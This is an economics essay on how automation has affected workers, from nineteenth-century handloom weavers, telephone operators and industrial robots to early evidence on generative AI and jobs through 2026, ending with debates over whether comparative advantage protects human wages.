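Before their later troubles, England's handloom weavers benefited from the mechanisation of spinning. Women across England had spun yarn by hand in their cottages, taking more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Hand spinning largely disappeared, and many families lost the wife's earnings. But cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen,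 2017) reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806, and that they earned two or three times as much as a labourer during this period.

Then the pay collapsed. The weekly wages below come from a series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Weekly pay (old pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
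| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | 99 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 97% | – |

In 1820 there were more weavers than ever, but their real pay had more than halved in 14 years, so job numbers alone would have given a misleading picture of how they were doing. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average of the four amounts fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. Weavers who petitioned Parliament for help had a reason to exaggerate, but several independent sources show the same decline.

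Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom. It can hardly have been the only cause before 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Handweaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so new workers kept entering the trade. The number of handloom weavers rose by 30 percent between 1806 and 1820, which must have pushed down their pay. After 1820 power looms spread quickly and destroyed both the weavers' pay and their jobs.

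Other jobs in the cotton industry did not make up for the loss. Between 1806 and 1820, the industry's workforce, in factories and at handlooms, grew by about a third, but average weekly pay fell from 200 pence to 108. Factory workers' weekly pay rose from 121 pence to 124, but fell slightly after inflation.

Handloom weavers had several reasons to stay in the trade. Some preferred being poor and independent to working under factory discipline. But factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, and machines had already taken over most spinning. Factory owners also preferred to hire women for the power looms, because they could pay women less than the handloom weavers had earned. Average wages in the rest of the economy were flat, so weavers had no obvious alternative.

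Other people did gain. Buyers got cheaper cloth, and many factory owners grew rich. Building labourers in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, earned about as much as handloom weavers around 1770, but three to four times as much by the middle of the nineteenth century. The share of British families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. So the economy was creating new jobs, but few of them can have gone to ageing weavers.

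Allen argues that handloom weavers' high pay in the good years helped to bring about the power loom, which later ruined them. Early power looms were slow. A good handloom weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle per minute over a day, while the first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35. Allen calculates that, with an improved machine for preparing the yarn, a power loom needed only 33 passes per minute to compete with weavers on golden-age pay. If the weavers had earned only as much relative to labourers as they did around 1770, it would have needed about 70. Inventors would then have had to spend many more years and much more money before they could sell any cloth.

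Evidence from Ireland supports this argument. Linen weavers there earned little, and manufacturers still used handlooms in the 1840s, although power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. Manufacturers switched to power looms after the Famine, when wages rose. So when automating one task raises pay for the next, as spinning machines did for weavers, it also makes automating the next task more profitable.

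### Telephone operators

Economists can follow individual workers much better in a later case, the automation of telephone switching. In the early twentieth century, most phone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed machines that connected local calls automatically when the caller turned a dial.

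Cities switched to dial telephones in different years, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with their workers. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure the effects. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Then they compared changes in women's work in 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with changes over the same years in more than 2,500 cities that had not yet switched.

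Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the study allows for different trends in cities of different sizes. With this adjustment, young women's employment, marriage and schooling followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the switch, which makes it more plausible that the later differences came from the machines.

After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross looked for them in the census taken ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, which let them trace more than 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

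Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 9 percentage points less likely to still be operators at a telephone company than those from other cities. For women who had been over 25 at the start, the difference was about 14 points. Some had found other jobs at telephone companies, but overall the affected operators were less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Most women at the time left paid work as they got older anyway, which probably made the average loss smaller.

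A government survey in two of the cities covered 78 women who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, for example in shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were just as likely to have a job as young women before them, even though one of the most common first jobs had nearly vanished. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, and some took restaurant jobs, which paid less. The limited wage records from that period show no fall in local wages.

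The machines raised productivity only a little, so the new jobs did not come from the telephone industry or from cheaper calls. Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new work for young women who would once have become operators. This is the reinstatement effect, which is rarely seen so directly. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those that the Great Depression had hit hard, where fewer employers had work for these women.

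The study is good evidence that a local economy can replace the jobs lost in a large occupation within about a decade. It is weaker evidence about automation on a much larger scale, because the machines removed about 2 percent of young women's jobs in each city while offices all over the country wanted more clerical workers. If machines had also started to type letters in those years, the next group of young women might have had a much harder time finding work.

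### Industrial robots

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how a more recent technology, factory robots, affected American commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. Simply comparing areas with many robots to areas with few could mislead, because a factory may buy robots when business is good. They therefore estimated each area's exposure from the industries it already had and how fast robots were spreading in those industries more generally.

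Suppose car makers add 10 robots for every thousand workers and other industries add none. An area where 20 percent of people work in car factories has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and an area where 2 percent do has an exposure of 0.2. If employment falls more in the first area, robots may be the reason, regardless of how many its own factories bought.

The published version of *Robots and Jobs* reports that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them working, this means 60 more robots and 200 fewer people in work, or about three jobs lost per robot. A person who earned 40,000 dollars a year would lose 168 dollars a year. These are averages for the whole area, but a welder who loses a job to a robot loses far more.

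The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been doing worse than others before then. The effect also remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring, the decline of routine jobs and other computer equipment. Its size is less certain. Their 2017 version put the effect at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages, and NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017) put the loss at 5.6 jobs per robot.

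Comparing areas also misses gains that all areas share. If robots make cars cheaper, the savings create jobs in exposed and unexposed areas alike. Economists have to make assumptions about these gains to estimate the effect on the whole country. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the net effect is hard to measure.

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison between local areas in Germany. They found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs, as in the United States, but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Workers already in the affected factories were more likely to stay with their employer, often doing different tasks. The losses fell mainly on young workers, because factories hired fewer of them.

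This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the telephone operators, when the existing workers lost and the next generation adjusted. The technology may explain part of the difference, since an exchange that switched to dial had little other work for most of its operators. German workers also had strong unions and works councils, which can persuade a firm to retrain people instead of dismissing them. Figures for total employment therefore don't show whether automation hurt existing workers or the next generation.

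### Why a firm can add jobs while its industry loses them

Studies of individual firms often look more encouraging than studies of whole areas. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10 percent on average, while non-adopters lost many jobs.

Suppose ten furniture factories each employ 100 people and sell 1,000 chairs a month. One of them buys robots and then needs 6 workers instead of 10 for every 100 chairs. It lowers its price and doubles its sales to 2,000 chairs. Because chairs are cheaper, total sales rise slightly, from 10,000 to 10,300, but sales at the other nine factories fall from 9,000 to 8,300.

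| | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Factory with robots | 100 | 120 |
| Nine other factories | 900 | 830 |
| All ten | 1,000 | 950 |

Robots can add jobs at one factory while the industry loses them. Suppose a factory installs robots and hires 20 people, but its industry as a whole loses 50 jobs. A study that compares the factory with its competitors would make the robots look even better than the 20 hires do, because the competitors' losses widen the gap. To measure the effect on the industry, a study has to count job gains and losses at all firms. Successful firms are also more likely to buy robots, so some of their growth would have happened anyway.

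*Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, examined employment at about 55,000 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. The 598 firms that adopted robots were large and employed about a fifth of the sector's workers. They added jobs, but their competitors seem to have lost more, so employment tended to fall overall where robots spread.

Total employment in the industry does not have to fall. If customers had bought 12,000 chairs instead of 10,300, the nine other factories would have sold 10,000 and employed 1,000 people, and industry employment would have grown to 1,120. As with cotton cloth, whether employment rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand. Workers in an exporting industry may also gain at the expense of foreign workers, whom a national study leaves out.

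### What reviews of many studies find

Because the results differ so much, some economists have reviewed large numbers of studies. Kerstin Hötte, Melline Somers and Angelos Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Technology and Jobs*, covered 127 studies of technological change over the previous four decades. Most studies that looked for job displacement found it, but across the literature as a whole, technology created more jobs than it removed. Workers in manufacturing and those with few qualifications tended to lose. Anne Jurkat, Rainer Klump and Florian Schneider (2023) reviewed studies of how robots affect wages and found an average effect close to zero.

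These reviews are good evidence against the claim that recent technology has caused mass unemployment. They are less useful for judging the size of the effects, because the studies they combine measure different things. A study of firms that adopt robots and a study of the regions around them can correctly find opposite effects, as in the furniture example. An average wage effect of zero could mean either that nobody's pay changed or that some people gained as much as others lost.

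Most of these studies also count total jobs instead of tracking individual workers. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in work and machines take over the jobs of 100 of them. Ten years later, 60 of the 100 have worse-paid jobs and 40 have stopped working. Over the same decade, 250 other workers retire and 340 young people find their first job. Employment has risen by 5 percent, to 1,050, even though all 100 displaced workers earn less from work than they did before.

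Studies that follow the same people can find losses that job counts miss. In *Automatic Reaction* (2019), James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues tracked Dutch workers whose employers had made a large investment in automation. Over the next five years, these workers lost on average about a tenth of one year's earnings in total, mainly through time without work, and older workers lost more. Feigenbaum and Gross found the telephone operators' losses only by tracking each woman even if her name had changed. Ordinary census tables compare successive groups of young women, and in those cities the later groups were as likely to have a job as the earlier ones.

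## What the job market has shown since generative AI arrived

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the American job market as a whole looks fairly healthy. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). In the same month, 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Many economists prefer this prime-age share to the unemployment rate because it leaves out most students and retired people and does not improve when people give up looking for work. The share averaged 79.9 percent in 2022 and 80.7 percent in both 2023 and 2024, according to official figures collected by the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025).

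Hiring was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. But the estimate of jobs lost comes from a sample of businesses and government agencies, and a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment could well have risen slightly that month. Over the previous six months, employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month.

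Pay did worse than employment. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by about 3.7 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. Yet in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson puts productivity growth at over 2 percent a year, the best sustained stretch since the late 1990s. But one year of high inflation is weak evidence about the effects of a technology.

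### Why the totals cannot isolate AI

Employment totals don't show how many people would have had jobs without AI, because several other things changed at the same time. The population is ageing and immigration has slowed, so unemployment need not rise when employers add few jobs. Berger estimates that the labour force grew by only 337,000 in the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Investment in AI also creates jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing. If AI removed 50,000 office jobs and added 50,000 in factories, total employment would not change.

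The economist Noah Smith thinks this uncertainty favours the optimists. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026), he points out that tariffs and the war with Iran should have reduced employment, so it is hard to see what could be hiding large job losses from AI. Slower immigration is not a good explanation either, because the share of prime-age people in work already adjusts for population size. This is a good argument against losses in the many millions, but not against losses that fall on a small group, and the best American evidence concerns such a group.

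### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample contains the same firms throughout, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the measure that asks whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Then they compared changes in employment since ChatGPT's release:

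| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | about +4% |
| All ages and occupations | about +6% |

If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 percent, there would have been 110 young workers in those jobs for every 100 in 2022. There were 89, which is 19 percent fewer. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

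Firms hired fewer of these young people, while departures fell at least as much in the exposed occupations as elsewhere, so the 19 percent figure does not mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. The figure also depends on growth in the comparison group. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and then ten newcomers who would have become programmers become nurses instead. Exposed jobs now employ 90 young people, 18 percent fewer than the 110 in less exposed jobs, although nobody is out of work. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent while employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent, so young workers overall fell behind by much less than 19 percent.

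Losses on this scale barely affect the national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in those two groups removes at most 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample. If the same happened across the whole country, it would lose about a million jobs over 43 months, or 24,000 a month, which is far too few to stand out in the monthly figures.

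The kind of AI use also matters. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask its model Claude to do a task or help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where AI mainly helps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge gained from years of practice.

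So far, base pay has changed little. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear link to their jobs' exposure to AI, and real pay grew only slightly more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs than for others. Firms may be slow to change wages, or AI may be making some tasks in a job more valuable and others less so. The pay records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects.

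### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

The US central bank began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms that depended on cheap borrowing may have stopped hiring for that reason. The spread of remote work may also have made junior staff harder to train. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed occupations again, adjusting for how much each depends on interest rates, remote work or college graduates:

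| Adjustment | Growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the pattern, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office jobs. The results for remote work are also in dispute, because other researchers, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much more of the pattern.

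Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. This could be because something unrelated to AI hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true effect could lie anywhere between the top and bottom rows, and the bottom estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

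The timing also leaves the cause of the decline uncertain. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic because office workers could work from home. Relative to employment in the least exposed jobs, it peaked in mid-2020 at 13 points above its earlier level, returned to roughly that level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere return to normal would have stopped in 2022. This is a fair point, but the decline was about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT arrived. AI may have replaced the earlier cause, or the earlier cause may have continued.

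The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national effect. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree on education, health care and public administration. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at smaller ones.

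### Denmark, Norway and France

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys about chatbots to official Danish earnings records and compares how earnings and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release. On a salary of 50,000 dollars, 2 percent is 1,000 dollars a year.

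The result also held for heavy users and for early-career jobs, which seems to contradict the American study. The Danish data cover a shorter period, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the American gap was already large in 2024. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss any change that affected both. If most employers decided to wait and see before hiring juniors, whether or not they used chatbots, juniors would have a harder time finding work, but the comparison would show no effect.

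The economist Øystein Hernæs reports that in Norway, employment has grown by 0.1 percent since October 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed. Hernæs found no relative decline for young workers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

The French results are closer to the American ones. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the difference at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Total employment did not clearly differ between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, partly because fewer contracts ended.

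Hiring and departures have both fallen in the United States since 2022, in jobs more exposed to AI and in those less exposed. Such a slowdown hurts young people most, whether or not AI is involved, because it can reduce openings for newcomers even when total employment stays the same. For example, if a firm of 100 people goes from 20 leaving and 20 joining each year to 12 leaving and 12 joining, it still employs 100 people but has 40 percent fewer openings.

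| Country | Young people in exposed jobs | Workers overall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment 19% behind that in less exposed jobs | No widespread losses |
| France | Permanent hiring fell more than in other jobs | No clear difference at firms that use AI intensively |
| Denmark | No clear effect on early-career earnings or hours | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Norway | No clear relative decline, but an imprecise estimate | Almost the same growth in the most and least exposed jobs |

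None of these studies finds that AI has caused a large fall in overall employment. They differ on young workers, partly because they measure different things. Hiring can fall years before the number of people employed does, and either can fall without changing the pay of those who already have jobs.

Employers expect larger effects soon. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in the year for *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*. Two thirds of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, but only 31 percent of those using it had noticed a productivity gain. Over the next three years, firms expect larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but they do not expect to lower their prices much. If they are right, customers will have little reason to buy more, and cheaper production will not create jobs the way it did for cotton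 weavers in the nineteenth century.

### Software developers

Software development is a good place to look for effects because AI already does much of the work. Smith writes that engineers produce less and less code themselves and spend more time telling AI what to write. Yet developers' share of the American workforce was close to its highest ever in August 2026 and rising steeply, according to a chart by Berger that Smith reproduces. This suggests that demand for software is elastic enough for developers to gain from cheaper code, as Richmond's model-generated estimates also implied.

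Smith's explanation is that AI creates new tasks. Engineers have to decide what AI should build, check the code and fit it into products, while others improve AI or find uses for it. Some of this work is new, but experienced developers already planned software and checked other people's code before AI. For them, AI may have automated part of the job and made the rest more valuable, without adding many new tasks. The Danish surveys are better evidence of new work than Smith's examples. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had added tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into their systems, though these had not yet raised average earnings.

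The rising share also hides what happens to beginners. Suppose there are 1,000 developers, 100 of them under 26. If the number of young developers falls by a fifth, to 80, and the number of older ones rises by a tenth, to 990, the occupation still grows by 7 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that early-career employment has fallen substantially in occupations including software development. For a time after ChatGPT appeared, young developers' average pay rose somewhat faster than that of older ones, but that may only mean that firms had stopped hiring the lower-paid beginners.

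Smith is therefore right that AI has not ended programming as an occupation, and the evidence counts against the prediction that programmers would be the first to lose their jobs. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth. Some of the demand comes from the investment boom in AI itself and could fade with it. Smith also mentions companies that had to rehire engineers after trying to replace them with AI, but these are anecdotes.

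Fewer beginners now could mean too few experienced developers later. Brynjolfsson warns that if companies don't hire "at the base of the pyramid", they won't have experienced developers when they need them. A single firm has little reason to solve this problem, because a competitor can hire away the people it trains.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Adding up the layoffs that companies blame on AI is a poor way to measure its effect. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. Another may cut jobs without announcing a layoff, by not replacing people who leave. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the American payroll data suggest, a count of layoffs misses most of the effect. Layoffs may have risen for some workers, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence from California that college-educated workers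 in jobs exposed to AI face higher layoff rates.

### What the evidence rules out

In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. With today's labour force, this would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed Americans. No such rise had begun by late 2026, though the five years are not over. Brynjolfsson expects an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030, even with far more capable AI and faster productivity growth.

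The evidence rules out mass displacement of workers so far. It also makes large average effects on pay unlikely in the first two years of chatbots, at least in Denmark. AI may still have seriously harmed people starting their careers, or slowed wage growth in ways that are hard to detect because of higher prices and interest rates.

It is too early to know whether experienced workers will stay as safe as they have been. The Danish results cover the period before AI agents could complete long programming tasks on their own, and even the American payroll data stop in June 2026. If agents begin to replace experienced staff, departures from jobs exposed to AI should rise and the employment of older workers in those jobs should start to fall, but the payroll data show neither.

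It is also unclear what happened to the young people whom firms did not hire. Payroll records count people who have jobs, so they cannot show whether someone who missed out on a first programming job is now a nurse, a student or unemployed. Economists needed census records from ten years later to find out what happened to the telephone operators.

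## Does comparative advantage protect wages?

AI could eventually outperform experienced workers as well as beginners. Some economists expect people to keep good jobs even if AI becomes better than they are at everything, because people would still have a comparative advantage in something. This means they could produce it at a lower opportunity cost than AI, giving up less of other things to make it.

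Suppose an AI can write 100 reports in an hour or, by controlling kitchen robots, cook 10 meals. A person can write one report or cook one meal in that time. For each meal, the AI gives up 10 reports and the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking despite being ten times slower at it. If the person spends an hour cooking a meal instead of writing a report, the AI can cook one fewer meal and use the six minutes saved to write ten more reports. People then get as many meals as before and nine more reports.

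So there is something useful for the person to do, but it may not pay well. A customer can get a meal by hiring the person for an hour or the AI for six minutes, so the person can't earn more than a tenth of what an AI-hour costs:

| Price of an AI-hour | Most a person can earn per hour by cooking | Most a person can earn per hour by writing reports |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| $50 | $5 | $0.50 |
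| $5 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row. In any task, the person's hourly wage can't exceed the price of an AI-hour divided by the ratio of AI's hourly output to the person's. This ceiling applies only if customers can hire as much AI as they want at the going price and don't care who does the work. Pascual Restrepo derives a similar limit for a whole economy.

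### Why AI might stay expensive

Noah Smith, who thinks AI has so far not taken people's jobs, has also made the best-known case that wages could stay high. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) uses a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from far more profitable deals.

In Smith's main example, a certain amount of compute (the computing capacity that runs AI) can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it to see a patient would forgo $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

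Smith also responds to readers who expect compute to become extremely cheap. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and richer people will pay more for the most valuable things AI can do, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else. If income per person reached $10 million a year, Smith thinks, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

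The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute, which human brains don't use. Energy and land don't meet this condition because people need them too, and the owners of AI might outbid them. In the 2026 reissue of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that good jobs for everyone are possible rather than guaranteed, and favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use.

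Smith is right that no amount of AI can abolish comparative advantage. But wages depend on the price of one more hour of AI, which can fall even while AI as a whole creates more value. Suppose people have uses worth at least $1,000 an hour for 1,000 hours of AI a day, and uses worth at least $5 an hour for 100,000 hours. If data centres supply 1,000 hours a day, the price can stay at $1,000, but if they supply 100,000, it falls to about $5. Growing wealth might make every use ten times as valuable, which would raise the price at that larger supply to about $50. Whether human cooks gain or lose depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than the supply of compute.

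Over time, high prices also encourage companies to build more data centres. If an AI-hour sells for $1,000 and costs $5 to provide, they have good reason to keep building until the price is close to $5. Smith suggests that rising factory costs might stop them, citing Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the compute, so the rule does not show that each AI-hour will stay expensive.

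A 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, defends Smith's view by pointing to physical limits on computer chips. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the article estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are the size of a single atom. But if costs fell in proportion, that 140-fold improvement would still cut the price of an AI-hour from $1,000 to about $7, and the cook's ceiling from $100 to about 70 cents. Better software could lower that ceiling further.

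Compute could also stay scarce because people keep finding new work for it. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models the cost of turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 percent of problems, each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $30, firms keep creating tasks until they have used all the compute, and will pay up to $50 for the compute in each attempt. People are then worth hiring because they save compute. If preparing a task costs $80 or more, firms stop creating tasks, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. If AI can also work without human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

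Garicano concludes that people become redundant only if three conditions hold together: AI can work alone, there is more compute than work for it, and new tasks cost too much to create. But in the model every solved problem has the same value, regardless of how many problems AI has already solved. If the millionth new task is worth much less than the first, compute may become cheap even when preparing a task costs little. Wages in the model can also be above zero but too low to live on.

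### Barnett's model of falling wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that people will always have a comparative advantage and argues that their wages could collapse anyway. In Barnett's basic model, total output is

*Y = A × L^a × K^b*

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how much output grows when labour or capital grows. AI that can do all human work counts as additional labour. In a competitive market, the wage is the marginal product of labour:

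*wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b*

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage. For example, let *a* be 0.6 and *b* be 0.4, and suppose AI increases the effective supply of labour tenfold while capital and technology stay the same. The wage is multiplied by 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.4, so it falls by about 60 percent. Output nearly quadruples, so this argument does not rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy. Human workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 6 percent.

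Barnett calls this version potentially misleading, because AI would also help to build factories and invent things. The results change a great deal when other inputs grow:

| What changes | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour grows tenfold | 4 times | −60% |
| Labour grows tenfold, capital threefold | 6.2 times | −38% |
| Labour and capital both grow tenfold | 10 times | No change |
| Labour and capital grow tenfold, technology doubles | 20 times | +100% |
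| Labour and capital grow tenfold, but land is fixed | 7.9 times | −21% |

The last row adds land to the formula with an exponent of 0.1 and lowers the exponent on capital to 0.3. Doubling everything, including land, would still double output. But nobody can double the land, so each worker has less of it to work with, however many machines investors build.

The short-run danger is that AI spreads faster than the things it needs to work with. Barnett points out that doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. New technology could make up for this, and Barnett thinks wages may well stay high for many years after AGI arrives.

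In the long run, Barnett expects technology to approach physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10 to the power 129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress must eventually slow, but not that it will slow within a century. Until progress slows, fixed land may do little harm to wages. In the table's last row, a 26 percent improvement in technology would restore the old wage.

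In the formula, land receives a tenth of all income however scarce it becomes, but a fixed input like land could matter more if other inputs can't easily replace it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that when production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation.

Barnett guesses there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are personal judgements, not results of the model. They allow for the possibility that laws will protect human workers or that customers will prefer them.

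People with low wages would not have to be poor, because they could live on investments, government benefits or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. But this depends on people owning something or having a secure claim on those who do. Barnett adds that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and could not then fall back on their wages.

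### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a simplified example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or carry a ton of goods 5 miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry a ton 50 miles. The horse gives up 5 miles of transport for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. This frees the tractor to carry a ton another 10 miles. If hauling a ton earns 20 cents a mile, the horse adds 2 dollars a day. If tractors push the price down to 5 cents, the horse adds only 50 cents, and a farmer will get rid of it if it costs a dollar a day to keep.

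The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). Earlier machines had not reduced the number of horses. In nineteenth-century England, trains took over long-distance transport, but horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

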